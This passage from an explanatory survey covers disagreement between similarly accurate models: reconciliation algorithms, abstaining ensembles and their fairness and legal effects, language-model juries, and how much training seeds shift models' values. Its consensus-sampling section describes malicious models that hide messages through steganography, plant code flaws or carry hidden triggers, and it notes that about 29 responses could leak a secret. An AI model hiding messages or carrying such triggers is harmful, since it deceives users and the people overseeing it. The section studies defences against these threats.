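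Someone could also propose a third model that disagrees with the first two about many people. Each new reconciliation would normally require fresh data. Roth and colleagues propose "contestable models", which come with a fixed set of outcome data. Anyone can contest such a model by naming a group of people, including one on which a rival model disagrees. If the group is large and the model's average forecast for it is clearly wrong, the model is corrected. Otherwise, the challenge fails. Repeatedly reusing the data could lead to corrections that fit chance patterns, so the procedure adds random noise to its measurements.

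Every successful challenge lowers the Brier score by at least a fixed amount, so only a limited number can succeed. The number of challenges that a dataset can support grows exponentially with the dataset's size. In principle, a developer could therefore test a forecasting model against many successors using the same data, as long as new cases keep coming from the same population.

### Tests on real data

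The original work contained no experiments. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) presents the first implementation and tests it on five datasets common in fairness research. These cover criminal defendants (the COMPAS data), German loan applicants, violent crime in US communities, and two sets of US census records. The researchers trained models on 60% of each dataset, used 20% for the corrections and kept 20% for testing.

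Reconcile was tested on pairs of models whose Brier scores were at most 0.05 apart but whose forecasts differed by more than 0.2 on at least 5% of cases. Some pairs were different types of model trained on the same data, and others were the same type trained on different people or features. Reconcile finished in one to seven rounds in all 4,517 runs, while the theorem's limits for these pairs ranged from 344 to 5,256 rounds. Disagreement fell to zero in nearly all cases, and the models became more accurate on every dataset.

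Zero disagreement here means no two forecasts were more than 20 points apart, although Behzad and colleagues report that the two models often became identical. A difference of 0.05 in Brier score is also large for models that are supposed to be equally good, so some of the improvement may come from correcting a model that was already clearly worse.

The researchers then used Reconcile to combine whole sets of models. They reconciled two models, kept one of the results, reconciled it with a third, and continued until they had used every model. Averaged over the classification datasets, the final Brier score was 0.032 lower than that of a majority vote and 0.012 lower than that of picking a model at random. But on the crime data, where the task was to predict a rate, plain averaging had a squared error 0.13 lower than Reconcile's, possibly because correcting a group's average can shift forecasts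 that were already accurate past the right value. The researchers did not compare Reconcile with averaged probabilities on the other datasets, so it is unclear whether it beats averaging there.

The order in which the models are reconciled also affects the result. On one of the census datasets, one order gave a final error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. On the COMPAS data, measures of the disagreement remaining within a set of models differed by more than 0.1 between some orders. A person's forecast can therefore still depend on an arbitrary choice, now of the order of reconciliation rather than of the model.

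Reconcile was more robust to bad models than majority voting. Behzad and colleagues replaced the models in a set one by one with models that guessed at random. Two or three replacements made the majority vote much less accurate, but the reconciled model stayed more accurate than the vote until every model was guessing. In another test, they made one of two models forecast at random for a racial minority. Reconciliation made that model almost as accurate for the minority as the other one, whereas averaging would have kept some of the random error.

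The theorems accompanying these two results are much weaker than the experiments. By one theorem, a bad model, once reconciled with a good one, has a Brier score at most 4ε + 3α above the good model's. With the researchers' settings this margin is 0.95, while a model that always forecasts 50% has a Brier score of only 0.25. The theorem about minorities applies only if the group makes up at least the square root of 0.95, or 97%, of the population. The theorems become informative only when ε and α are much smaller, which requires far more data.

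Behzad and colleagues also applied the method to estimates of how much a treatment helps different groups of people. In tests on data about twins and about US high-school students, it took 1 to 18 rounds and again removed nearly all the disagreement.

### Errors that all the models share

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) combines a version of Reconcile with two other methods. All three use a validation set, which is data with known outcomes that developers hold back from training.

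In pairwise reconciliation, the researchers repeatedly pick the pairs of models that disagree most and correct whichever model has the larger error on the disputed cases. The correction moves that model's forecasts towards a compromise between the observed outcomes and the average forecast of all the original models. The researchers keep the correction only if it lowers the error on the validation set, and then apply it to new cases where the same two models disagree in the same direction. Part of the resulting agreement is built into the method, because the correction pulls models towards the average forecast as well as towards the outcomes.

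Local patching corrects one model at a time. For each new case, it finds the most similar cases in the validation set and checks whether the model's forecasts for them are mostly too high or too low. If so, it shifts the new forecast in the opposite direction. It does not need a second model, so it can in principle correct an error that every model makes.

In outlier correction, the researchers treat a recorded outcome as faulty if the models' average forecast strongly contradicts it. They reverse such outcomes in the training data and can then retrain the models. In the validation data, they replace them with the average forecast. This helps if the records are wrong, but if the models are all wrong in the same way, it erases the evidence that could have revealed their mistake.

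Haghighat and colleagues tested the methods on four classification tasks from the COMPAS and census data. For each task they kept the 25 models with the lowest error on the validation set, and repeated everything with ten random seeds. Two forecasts counted as conflicting if they differed by more than five points. The table shows the range of average changes across the four tasks, compared with plain averaging of the 25 models. "Local error" is the average gap between a forecast and the outcomes of the 30 most similar validation cases.

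| Method | Disagreement rate | Local error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise reconciliation | −91% to −99.8% | −1% to −5% | −0.7% to +2.6% |
| Local patching | −19% to −40% | −6% to −14% | −0.5% to −4.2% |
| Reconciliation and patching | −89% to −99% | −6% to −14% | −0.1% to −2.3% |
| All three methods | −88% to −99% | −3% to −11% | −0.7% to +2.4% |

Reconciliation removed nearly all the disagreement but hardly changed the local error. Haghighat and colleagues conclude that reconciliation does not necessarily correct errors the models share and should be combined with local patching.

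The conclusion is right, but the measure of local error is weak evidence for it because it favors extreme forecasts. If 30% of the similar cases had the outcome, a correct forecast of 30% has an average gap of 0.42 from these outcomes, while an overconfident forecast of 0% has a gap of only 0.30. On all four tasks, majority voting lowered the local error more than any of the three methods did, although it makes forecasts more extreme and corrects no model. Some of the apparent benefit of local patching may have the same cause, especially since patching on its own reduced accuracy every time.

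Reconciliation acts only where models disagree, so it could have corrected very little on the chest X-rays that Lockfisch and colleagues studied, where models of the same design shared nearly all of their error. To find such errors, a developer has to compare the forecasts with outcomes even where the models agree.

### When forecasts lead to decisions

Two forecasts that nearly agree, such as 49% and 51%, can fall on opposite sides of a cut-off and lead to different decisions. Reconcile leaves such a small gap in place, and many patients may be close to the cut-off. This is one reason Du, Ngo and Wu (2024) argue in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* that agreement on probabilities is not enough.

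Their main example shows a different problem. The models end up agreeing fully, but one of them now leads to worse decisions. Half of the patients are healthy and half are ill. The forecasts below use one choice of numbers.

| | Healthy patients | Ill patients | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 45% | 35% | 50% |
| Second model | 55% | 45% | 100% |
| First model after Reconcile | 55% | 45% | 100% |

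The first model's forecasts average 40% and the second model's average 50%, and half of the patients are ill. If ε is 0.05, Reconcile raises all of the first model's forecasts by ten percentage points, which makes the two models identical and lowers the first model's Brier score from 0.3125 to 0.3025. But before this change, the first model recommended treatment for nobody, which was right for the healthy half. Now it recommends treatment for all the healthy patients and none of the ill ones.

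The example is artificial, since both models give healthy patients a higher risk than ill ones and would do worse than a constant forecast of 50%. It still proves that a lower Brier score and full agreement between models don't guarantee better decisions. Reconcile corrects the average forecast over a group, and the same shift can move some people in it across a cut-off in the wrong direction.

Du and colleagues propose a modified algorithm, ReDCal, which finds cases where the models recommend different actions. It needs a loss function, which specifies how bad each action is under each outcome. In each round, it corrects the model that is further off about the difference in loss between the two disputed actions. It then adjusts that model further until its estimate of the loss from each recommended action is about right on average. They prove that this lowers the Brier score and leaves few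 substantial disagreements about actions. The expected loss from the decisions can rise only by an amount that the user can make as small as they like.

One test of ReDCal used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with two existing image classifiers and randomly generated loss functions. Another used photographs of skin lesions, with two networks that picked the correct condition out of seven about 88% of the time, and the decision was whether to treat. In both tests, ReDCal led to decisions with lower losses than Reconcile, which sometimes made decisions worse on new images. Reconcile lowered the Brier score more, so a developer may have to choose between better probabilities and better decisions.

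ReDCal works only for the loss functions that its user lists in advance, so the hospital still has to decide how much worse it is to leave an ill patient untreated than to treat a healthy one. Observed outcomes can show how many patients with a given forecast were ill, but it is less clear whether any outcome could settle a disagreement about how much worse one error is than the other.

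## When should models that disagree give no answer?

Reconciliation needs many past cases with known outcomes, and for some decisions the outcomes come years later or never. Even without known outcomes, a developer can see where models disagree and have the system abstain there. The developer then has to choose how much disagreement is too much, and somebody has to deal with the cases where the system abstains.

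### Testing whether a majority could be chance

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, use a statistical test to decide when to abstain. Their selective ensemble works in four steps:

1. Train several models with the same recipe, each with its own random seed.
2. For a new case, count the votes for each possible answer.
3. Take the two answers with the most votes. Calculate how often fair coin tosses, one for each of these votes, would split at least as unevenly in either direction.
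4. If this probability is at most a chosen level α, such as 5%, give the leading answer. Otherwise abstain.

At the 5% level, an ensemble of five models abstains on every case. Even a unanimous vote is not enough to give an answer, because five fair coins all land the same way 6.25% of the time. Ten models need a vote of at least 9 to 1, because ten coins split that unevenly only 2.1% of the time, but split at least as unevenly as 8 to 2 10.9% of the time. Fifteen models need at least 12 to 3, and twenty need at least 15 to 5. The table shows how often ensembles of different sizes abstain on a yes-or-no question.

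| Models | Votes needed | Abstains if 60% of runs favour one answer | If 75% do | If 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | never enough | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 95% | 76% | 26% |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 87% | 38% | 1% |
| 100 | 61 to 39 | 54% | 0.1% | practically never |

Black and colleagues proved that, for any case, a selective ensemble gives an answer other than the recipe's most common one with probability at most α. Two ensembles contradict each other even less often. Even if runs split evenly between two answers, a 20-model ensemble answers only about 4% of the time, and two such ensembles give opposite answers less than 0.1% of the time.

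The guarantee concerns the answer that runs of the recipe give most often, which may be wrong. An ensemble that always abstained would also satisfy the guarantee, so it means little without the abstention rate. If the average abstention rate is at most β, the theorem limits disagreement between two ensembles only to 2(α + β), counting cases where one answers and the other abstains as disagreements.

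The test also requires a smaller share of the votes as the ensemble grows. With 1,000 models, 532 votes are enough at the 5% level. Other ensembles of that size would nearly always give the same answer or abstain, but a single model retrained with the same recipe might contradict it almost half the time.

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper and colleagues measure self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same recipe agree on a case. They train 101 models on different samples of the data and abstain if self-consistency is below a threshold, such as 75%. At 75%, at least 87 of the 101 models must agree, whereas the coin-toss test would accept 61. Adding models makes the estimate of self-consistency more precise but, unlike in the coin-toss test, leaves the required majority at about 85%.

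Both rules only count votes, so, as Banerjee and colleagues object, they treat a forecast of 51% like one of 99%.

### Seven datasets without a contradiction

Black and colleagues tested selective ensembles on seven datasets, most of them from finance and medicine. They trained 500 neural networks with different seeds for each of the five datasets without images, and 200 for each of the two image datasets. They then drew groups of 24 single models and groups of 24 ensembles from these pools (10 for image datasets) and counted the test cases on which at least two members of a group gave different answers.

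Single models disagreed on 57% of the German credit cases and on 4% to 10% of those in the other datasets. Selective ensembles never contradicted each other at any size. The five-model ensembles avoided this by abstaining on every case. The table shows how often the larger ones abstained at the 5% level.

| Data | Cases in dispute between single models | Abstention, 10 models | Abstention, 15 models | Abstention, 20 models |
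|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 57.0% | 29.1% | 20.5% | 16.5% |
| US census, income | 8.7% | 4.3% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Epileptic seizures | 6.0% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Warfarin dose | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Taiwanese credit | 8.2% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Clothing images | 6.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Colon tissue images | 3.7% | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.9% |

Much of the reduction in disputes comes from ordinary voting. On the five datasets without images, ordinary 20-model ensembles, which always answer, still disagreed on 1.3% to 15.5% of cases. Selective ensembles of the same size abstained on 1.4% to 16.5% of cases, and the two rates were close on each dataset. Abstention therefore removed the remaining contradictions by leaving about as many cases unanswered as had been disputed.

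Abstaining gave up few reliable answers. When a selective ensemble answers, it gives the same answer as an ordinary vote, so we can work out from the difference in their accuracy how the vote would have done on the cases where the ensemble abstained. On the two credit datasets and the census data, the vote would have been right on about half of those cases, no better than chance. In the census experiment in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, the error rate was close to 40% on the cases left unanswered and 8% on the rest.

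But selective ensembles were still often wrong when they answered. The warfarin task was to predict whether a patient needs a low, medium or high dose of this blood thinner. Ordinary 20-model ensembles chose the wrong category for 31.2% of patients, and selective ensembles were wrong for about 30.9% of the patients they gave an answer for. A hospital that measured only contradictions between selective ensembles would have found none, although nearly a third of the recommendations were wrong.

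Black and colleagues also found that models can agree on an answer for different reasons. They measured how strongly each input feature influenced a prediction, and on the German credit data two individual models shared, on average, little more than one of their five most influential features. They also proved that two classifiers can give identical answers everywhere while small changes in the inputs affect their scores in completely different ways. Averaging over an ensemble made the measures of influence more stable. A vote on the answers alone cannot reveal that models agree for different reasons, which might matter later if the models are used on cases unlike those in the test.

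### Who decides the open cases

With ten models, the bank in the German example would have to pass 29% of applications to its staff. A stricter test at the 1% level, which requires all ten models to agree, would raise that share to 45%. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, almost half of the cases in the COMPAS data on reoffending fell below the 75% threshold when the models were random forests. If the software gave no answer in all of these cases, it would be of little use to a court.

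Passing a case to a person helps only if the person decides it better than the model would. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, argue that it is often unclear whether this is so. A loan officer or judge can't observe the future either. They cite evidence that when lenders override a model, most of their decisions are no better than random or favour already advantaged groups. A few lenders do outperform the model, but nobody has found a reliable way to identify them in advance.

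Abstention also creates two kinds of procedure. Applicants with clear predictions get a quick decision based partly on the model, while the others wait longer and depend more on the judgement of an individual officer. If the model was trained on data from few members of a minority group, people from that group may get the slower procedure more often.

Models abstain more often for some groups than for others, and the size of the gap varies a great deal. In the experiments by Black and colleagues, 20-model ensembles abstained on 20.5% of younger German loan applicants and 13.0% of older ones. On the census data, they abstained on 3.0% of men and 1.3% of women. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict whether a student will answer a question correctly, with a threshold that made them abstain on about 20% of predictions. The abstention rates for girls, boys and students of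 unspecified gender were all between 19% and 22%. Rates were higher for older students, at 22–29% in school years 9 to 11 compared with 15–18% in years 5 to 8, probably because older students get harder questions.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a model with a confidence threshold abstains most often on the smallest subgroups, because it has the least evidence about them. The paper proposes using evidence from the broader groups these people belong to instead of abstaining. This gives more people an answer, but it brings back the reference class problem, since the broader group may differ from the smaller one in the respect that matters.

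Cooper and colleagues argue that abstaining more often for one group, and leaving those cases to another procedure, is better than giving that group less accurate and more arbitrary predictions. They also rarely found large differences between groups in how arbitrary the predictions were. Their argument is convincing if the other procedure is at least as good as the model, but much weaker if the alternative is a long wait or a biased officer.

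Abstention may also have legal consequences, which Sargeant and colleagues analyse under the UK's Equality Act 2010. A neutral rule can be indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage. An institution using such a rule must then show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The institution would have to consider less harmful alternatives, such as correcting the model's probabilities for the group or setting different thresholds.

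Instead of abstaining, they prefer to show the decision-maker the uncertain prediction with a yellow warning flag. Everyone then goes through the same procedure, and the decision-maker still has the information in the prediction. They consider this legally safer than abstention but are unsure whether it leads to better decisions. An officer might treat the flag as a reason to refuse someone the model had tentatively approved, and the evidence about lenders' overrides suggests this risk is real. The same evidence also counts against abstention, which leaves the whole decision to the officer.

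Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, propose resolving the conflict in the person's favour. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending, and built a set of similarly accurate models from data on about 17,500 releases. Their policy gives each inmate the lowest risk that any of these models assigns, so every inmate gets an assessment and nobody gets a higher risk level because of an arbitrary choice of model.

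The policy shifts the burden of uncertainty onto people whom a released inmate might harm. External auditors had already found that RisCanvi too often classifies people who go on to reoffend as low risk, and taking the minimum over several models can only lower the assigned risks further. The result also depends on how many models one includes, because each additional model can lower the minimum again. In this case the effect may be modest, since Singh and Castillo found that the models agreed much more often than in the theoretical worst case. The approach also requires a prediction that clearly favours the person concerned, which a patient with two conflicting diagnoses may not have.

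An institution could also misuse abstention. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes an attack called Mirage, in which a dishonest provider trains a model to give artificially low confidence scores for certain people, then cites this uncertainty to deny them a service. As a defence, an auditor can compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on a reference dataset. A model with 55% confidence but 95% accuracy on a group would fail this check. A cryptographic proof shows that the confidence scores come from the model the provider actually uses.

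### How abstention can make a system look consistent

If only contradictory answers count as disagreement, any system can look perfectly consistent by abstaining enough. The 20-model ensembles abstained on 16.5% of the German credit cases. If abstention counts as a separate answer, the theorem by Black and colleagues therefore guarantees only that two such ensembles differ on at most 43% of cases. The true figure is probably much lower, but people near the threshold can still easily get an answer from one ensemble and none from another, as with the medical ensembles of Lockfisch and colleagues.

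Developers can also reduce the visible disagreement before they apply the abstention rule. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* calls one version of this "super ensembling", in which each voter is itself an ensemble that has already taken a majority vote. Suppose 60% of single models would approve a loan. Two of them agree 52% of the time, so a rule with a 75% threshold abstains. But as in the earlier voting example, two majorities of 101 such models agree 96% of the time, so a system that uses these majorities as voters gives an answer, even though the single models are still split 60 to 40 on the applicant.

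As with any majority vote, this helps only where most of the single models are right. In the experiments, super ensembles abstained less often and more equally across groups than ensembles of single models, but they made more errors on the cases they answered. On the census data, their error rate on those cases was 14%, compared with 8% for ensembles of single models.

A report on a system that abstains when its models disagree needs to include at least the abstention rate, the error rate on the cases it answers, and the share of cases that switch between an answer and an abstention after retraining.

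### When language models agree on a wrong answer

Researchers can measure agreement between language models from different developers, not just between runs of one recipe. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models solve the same problems independently: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The method treats a unanimous answer as trustworthy and a split vote as a sign to pass on the problem. The usual alternative is to ask one model many times and take its most common answer, but this repeats that model's systematic errors. In a comparison of models with similar accuracy, a panel of four with less correlated errors did better than 32 answers from a single model.

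The panel can still be unanimously wrong, and Liu derives a formula for how often this should happen. It uses the models' average accuracy, the correlation between their errors, and the probability that a model gives the most common wrong answer when it errs. Suppose four models are each right 70% of the time and give the most common wrong answer half the time when they err. If their errors are independent, all four give this answer on 0.15⁴, or 0.05%, of problems. If the correlation is 0.5, the formula gives 0.8%, about 15 times as much.

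The four models' rate of agreeing on a wrong answer varied widely by subject. It was zero on 60 problems from a mathematics competition, 3% on graduate-level science questions, and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The panel's most common answer on MMLU-Pro was right only 45.8% of the time, so at least 24% of its unanimous answers were wrong.

The MMLU-Pro result cannot be due mainly to the format, although Liu argues that having ten options forces wrong answers to coincide. If four models picked independently and at random among nine wrong options, they would all pick the same one only once in 729 tries. The models must share misconceptions or be drawn to the same misleading options, unless the answer key contains many errors.

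Agreement is even less informative if the models talk to each other first, because their votes are then no longer independent evidence, though discussion may lead to better answers. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied language models that discuss medical questions over several rounds until they reach a consensus. On a set of medical exam questions, a randomly chosen correct consensus had a higher final agreement score than a randomly chosen wrong one only 51.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A score based on how the consensus had formed raised this to 69.6%. When the models saw counter-evidence, they changed 14.0% to 26.5% of their wrong conclusions, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of their correct ones.

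### Consensus sampling

Voting works for short answers, but two language models that write an essay or a computer program will almost never produce exactly the same text, even if both would rate either text as acceptable. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, therefore compare the probabilities that the models assign to a given text. Language models can calculate these by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens (words or parts of words).

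The main concern is harm that nobody can find by inspecting the output. A model could hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture (steganography) or plant a security flaw in a long program. For some steganographic methods, researchers have proved that no efficient test of the output alone can detect the message. But a model that hides a message gives its output a much higher probability than models that hide nothing would give it, and this difference can be measured.

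The user has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The user also chooses a maximum number of rounds, R. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it generate an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models assigns to this output.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k. Accept the output with a probability equal to this ratio.

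If the algorithm has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose there are three models and we assume that two are safe. If they assign an output the probabilities 0.10, 0.09 and 0.0001, the average of the two smallest is 0.04505 and the average of all three is about 0.0634, so the algorithm accepts the output with probability 0.04505/0.0634, or about 71%. If the probabilities are 0.10, 0.0001 and 0.0001, the averages are 0.0001 and 0.0334, and it accepts the output only about 0.3% of the time. The algorithm therefore rarely accepts an output that only one model would plausibly write. Such an output may well be harmless, or even better than what the others would write, but the algorithm cannot tell whether the model that favors it is malicious or just much better than the others.

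Kalai and colleagues proved that the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. In any round, the probability of generating a given output is the average of the probabilities that all k models assign to it. Multiplying this by the acceptance ratio gives the average of the s smallest probabilities, which cannot exceed the average over any s models, including the safest ones. Summing over all unsafe outputs shows that the risk in a single round is at most the average risk of the safest s models, so the risk over R rounds is at most R times that average.

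The bound applies to every possible set of outputs, so it holds without a definition of "unsafe". If two safe models each produce a certain kind of harmful output once in a million responses, ten rounds keep the risk below one in 100,000, even if the third model always produces it. Picking one of the three models at random would give a risk of about one in three. The method suits harms that safe models almost never cause. If the safe models themselves have a risk of 5%, ten rounds allow a risk of 50%, which makes the bound nearly useless.

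The abstention rate is (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the probability that a single round ends with an accepted output. To calculate Z, take the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models give each output, then add up these averages over all possible outputs. Z is 1 if all models are identical and 0 if every output has zero probability under at least s models. With Z at 0.2, the algorithm abstains 11% of the time after 10 rounds and about 1% of the time after 20. Doubling R doubles the limit on risk and squares the abstention rate. Kalai and colleagues proved that no method improves on this trade-off between worst-case risk and abstention.

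### Tests of consensus sampling and the problem of overlap

To test the method on images, Kalai and colleagues used Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates pictures token by token. For each of 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary pictures and a third hid an invented 20-digit credit card number in its pictures. The numbers were invisible, but a decoder recovered them from all 150 manipulated pictures. With s set to 2, consensus sampling never returned a manipulated picture. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

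This experiment checked that the mechanism works, but it gives little evidence about how often the mechanism would abstain in practice. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so their probabilities matched exactly. The third assigned almost no probability to ordinary pictures, so Z was about one half and the expected abstention rates were 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The results fit these rates, given that there were only 30 prompts. With so few prompts, the true rate of manipulated outputs could be as high as 12%, so the assurance comes more from the theorem than from the experiment.

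Independently trained language models may overlap very little, even if all are harmless. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation, and the overlap shrinks as the text gets longer. Suppose that at every word, one model is split 50–50 between two options and another is split 60–40. For a single word, the two distributions overlap by 90%. For a text of 500 such words, the overlap is at most 8%, and for 1,000 words at most 0.6%. Even if both models were safe, the algorithm would then abstain almost every time, unless the user allowed many more rounds and accepted the higher risk. Overlap is much easier to achieve for short, tightly specified outputs, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula.

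The method also requires several safe models, and it guarantees a limited abstention rate only if a majority of the models are safe. An attacker who plants a hidden trigger for bad behaviour would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. But if all the models share a weakness, the algorithm passes it on. Kalai and colleagues expect little protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, because the same jailbreak often works on many models. The guarantee also applies to only one response at a time. Each response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret, or about 2.3 bits with four rounds. The credit card number has 67 bits, so the theorem does not rule out that about 29 responses together could reveal it.

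*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for abstaining too often. Consensus sampling abstained 72% of the time in simulations based on the outputs of small Qwen models, with a minority of artificial unsafe models. The paper proposes an alternative that never abstains. If no output is accepted after R rounds, it returns one of the rejected candidates that came closest to acceptance. This raised the share of prompts that end with a response from a safe model, the paper's main measure of safety, from 20% to 83%.

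That measure counts every abstention as a failure of safety. Consensus sampling returned a response from an unsafe model on about 8% of prompts, and the alternative did so on 17%. When the unsafe models colluded, the figures were 16% and 32%. A user who prefers no answer to a dangerous one would be worse off with the alternative. The alternative may be better when giving no answer is dangerous, such as in an emergency. The paper proves a limit on each method's risk, but the alternative's limit includes an extra term for the forced answers, which is largest on prompts where the models overlap least.

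## How much does value-relevant behaviour vary between training runs?

Ensembling, reconciliation and abstention can stabilise a system's values only if those values vary by chance from one training run to the next. Studies of this variation have mostly used models with 1 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and repeated each training recipe only three to five times. Most repeated only fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model.

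### Changing only the seed

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on harmless question-and-answer datasets, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then sent every model 440 unsafe requests and counted how often it gave substantial help. In the most extreme case, a Llama model complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

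Part of that gap may come from the test, because the models chose their words partly at random. This randomness can give a rate based on 440 requests a standard deviation of up to two percentage points. When Fraser and colleagues tested a single fine-tuned model five times, its score also varied. But scores still varied somewhat between seeds when the researchers switched off this randomness, so training contributed too.

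In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied political opinions in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and varied the share of Democratic answers in the training data from 0% to 100%. Their agreement score is the share of answers that match the Democratic majority, among those that match either party's majority.

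They compared five training paths built from three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer a chosen answer to a rejected one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model generate several answers to a question and learn from their relative rewards. The table shows the standard deviation of the agreement score across three seeds, in percentage points. Each figure is a root mean square over eleven data mixtures.

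| Training path | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 5.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

Two runs of the noisiest recipe would typically differ by about 11 points, and two runs of the steadiest by less than 2. The spread is probably larger for balanced data, because models trained on one-sided data often score close to 0% or 100%, where they have little room to vary. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO generally makes a model less sensitive to the seed, while GRPO adds randomness because the model learns from answers it samples at random. But the path ending with GRPO and then DPO was the steadiest for Qwen3 and the noisiest for OLMo-2, and with only three seeds, these results don't establish a general rule.

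The seed can matter much more for a single trait. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with three seeds per dataset. They measured 32 cognitive biases on a scale from −1 to 1, where a negative score means the opposite of the usual human bias. One group of three OLMo models all scored 45% or 46% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but their scores for status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are, were −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27. If a developer picked one of these models by test accuracy, its status quo bias would be left to chance.

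Most of the biases varied less. Across all 32, the standard deviation between these three models averaged 0.10. That is still large compared with the biases themselves, whose average size was 0.11 after averaging over the seeds.

The largest model in these experiments was Qwen3.8-27B. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained it to give short answers without lists and checked whether this affected social stereotyping, which the training did not target. The test used 8,139 questions about social groups that the accompanying text does not answer, so the right answer is "unknown". With three seeds, the share of stereotyped answers rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points. The spread between seeds, 0.68 points, was larger than the smallest increase. Retesting one model on the same hardware changed the share by only about 0.01 points,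 so nearly all of the spread came from training.

Han also trained a version on short answers that kept their hedges and clarifying questions. With one seed, this training made the model answer these unanswerable questions 1.7 points more often, and with another, 2.5 points less often. A researcher who had trained only one model could have reported either an increase or a decrease, depending on the seed.

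### Effects of the recipe

Changes to the recipe often had much larger effects than changes to the seed. When Liu and colleagues raised the share of Democratic answers in the training data from 40% to 60%, the agreement score of a Llama model trained with SFT rose from 26% to 72%, an increase of about eleven times the standard deviation between seeds. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful with every seed. Han's three style-trained models all answered the unanswerable questions more often than the original model did. Three control models, trained on the same prompts with the original long answers, all answered them less often than the original model.

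The format of a test can also matter more than the seed. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the models' political preferences usually reversed too. The models had apparently learned, in part, to favour certain option numbers rather than the opinions themselves. An ensemble of such runs would keep this flaw, because all the runs learned from the same numbered options.

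Itzhak and colleagues tried to separate the effects of fine-tuning and pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They fine-tuned each of their two models on the other's dataset as well as its own. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, and the researchers found the same in publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. They conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining.

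The pattern is weaker than this conclusion suggests. On a measure of how clearly groups separate, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 means the groups overlap, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.03. Each pretrained model also came from a single pretraining run, so the experiment can't show whether a second run of the same recipe would have produced the same biases. This matters for any successor that a developer pretrains from scratch.

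### Do separate pretraining runs converge?

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared complete pretraining runs of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using five seeds for each size. It measured how much the models' predicted probabilities for the next word differed.

The models went through four phases. At first, they all gave every word nearly the same probability. They then became more alike as they learned how common each word is, and diverged sharply once they began to use context. In the last phase they slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster, while the smallest ended this phase about as far apart as they had started it. The models' predictions improved throughout, so models can become more accurate and less alike at the same time, as in the extreme example by Eaton and colleagues.

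By the end of training, the models agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they differed more on rare words than they had at the start. High average agreement can therefore hide disagreement about the words that carry most of the meaning. If the trend with size continues, much larger models would agree more closely across pretraining runs, but an experiment that stops at 410 million parameters is weak evidence that they would.

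### Path dependence in fine-tuning

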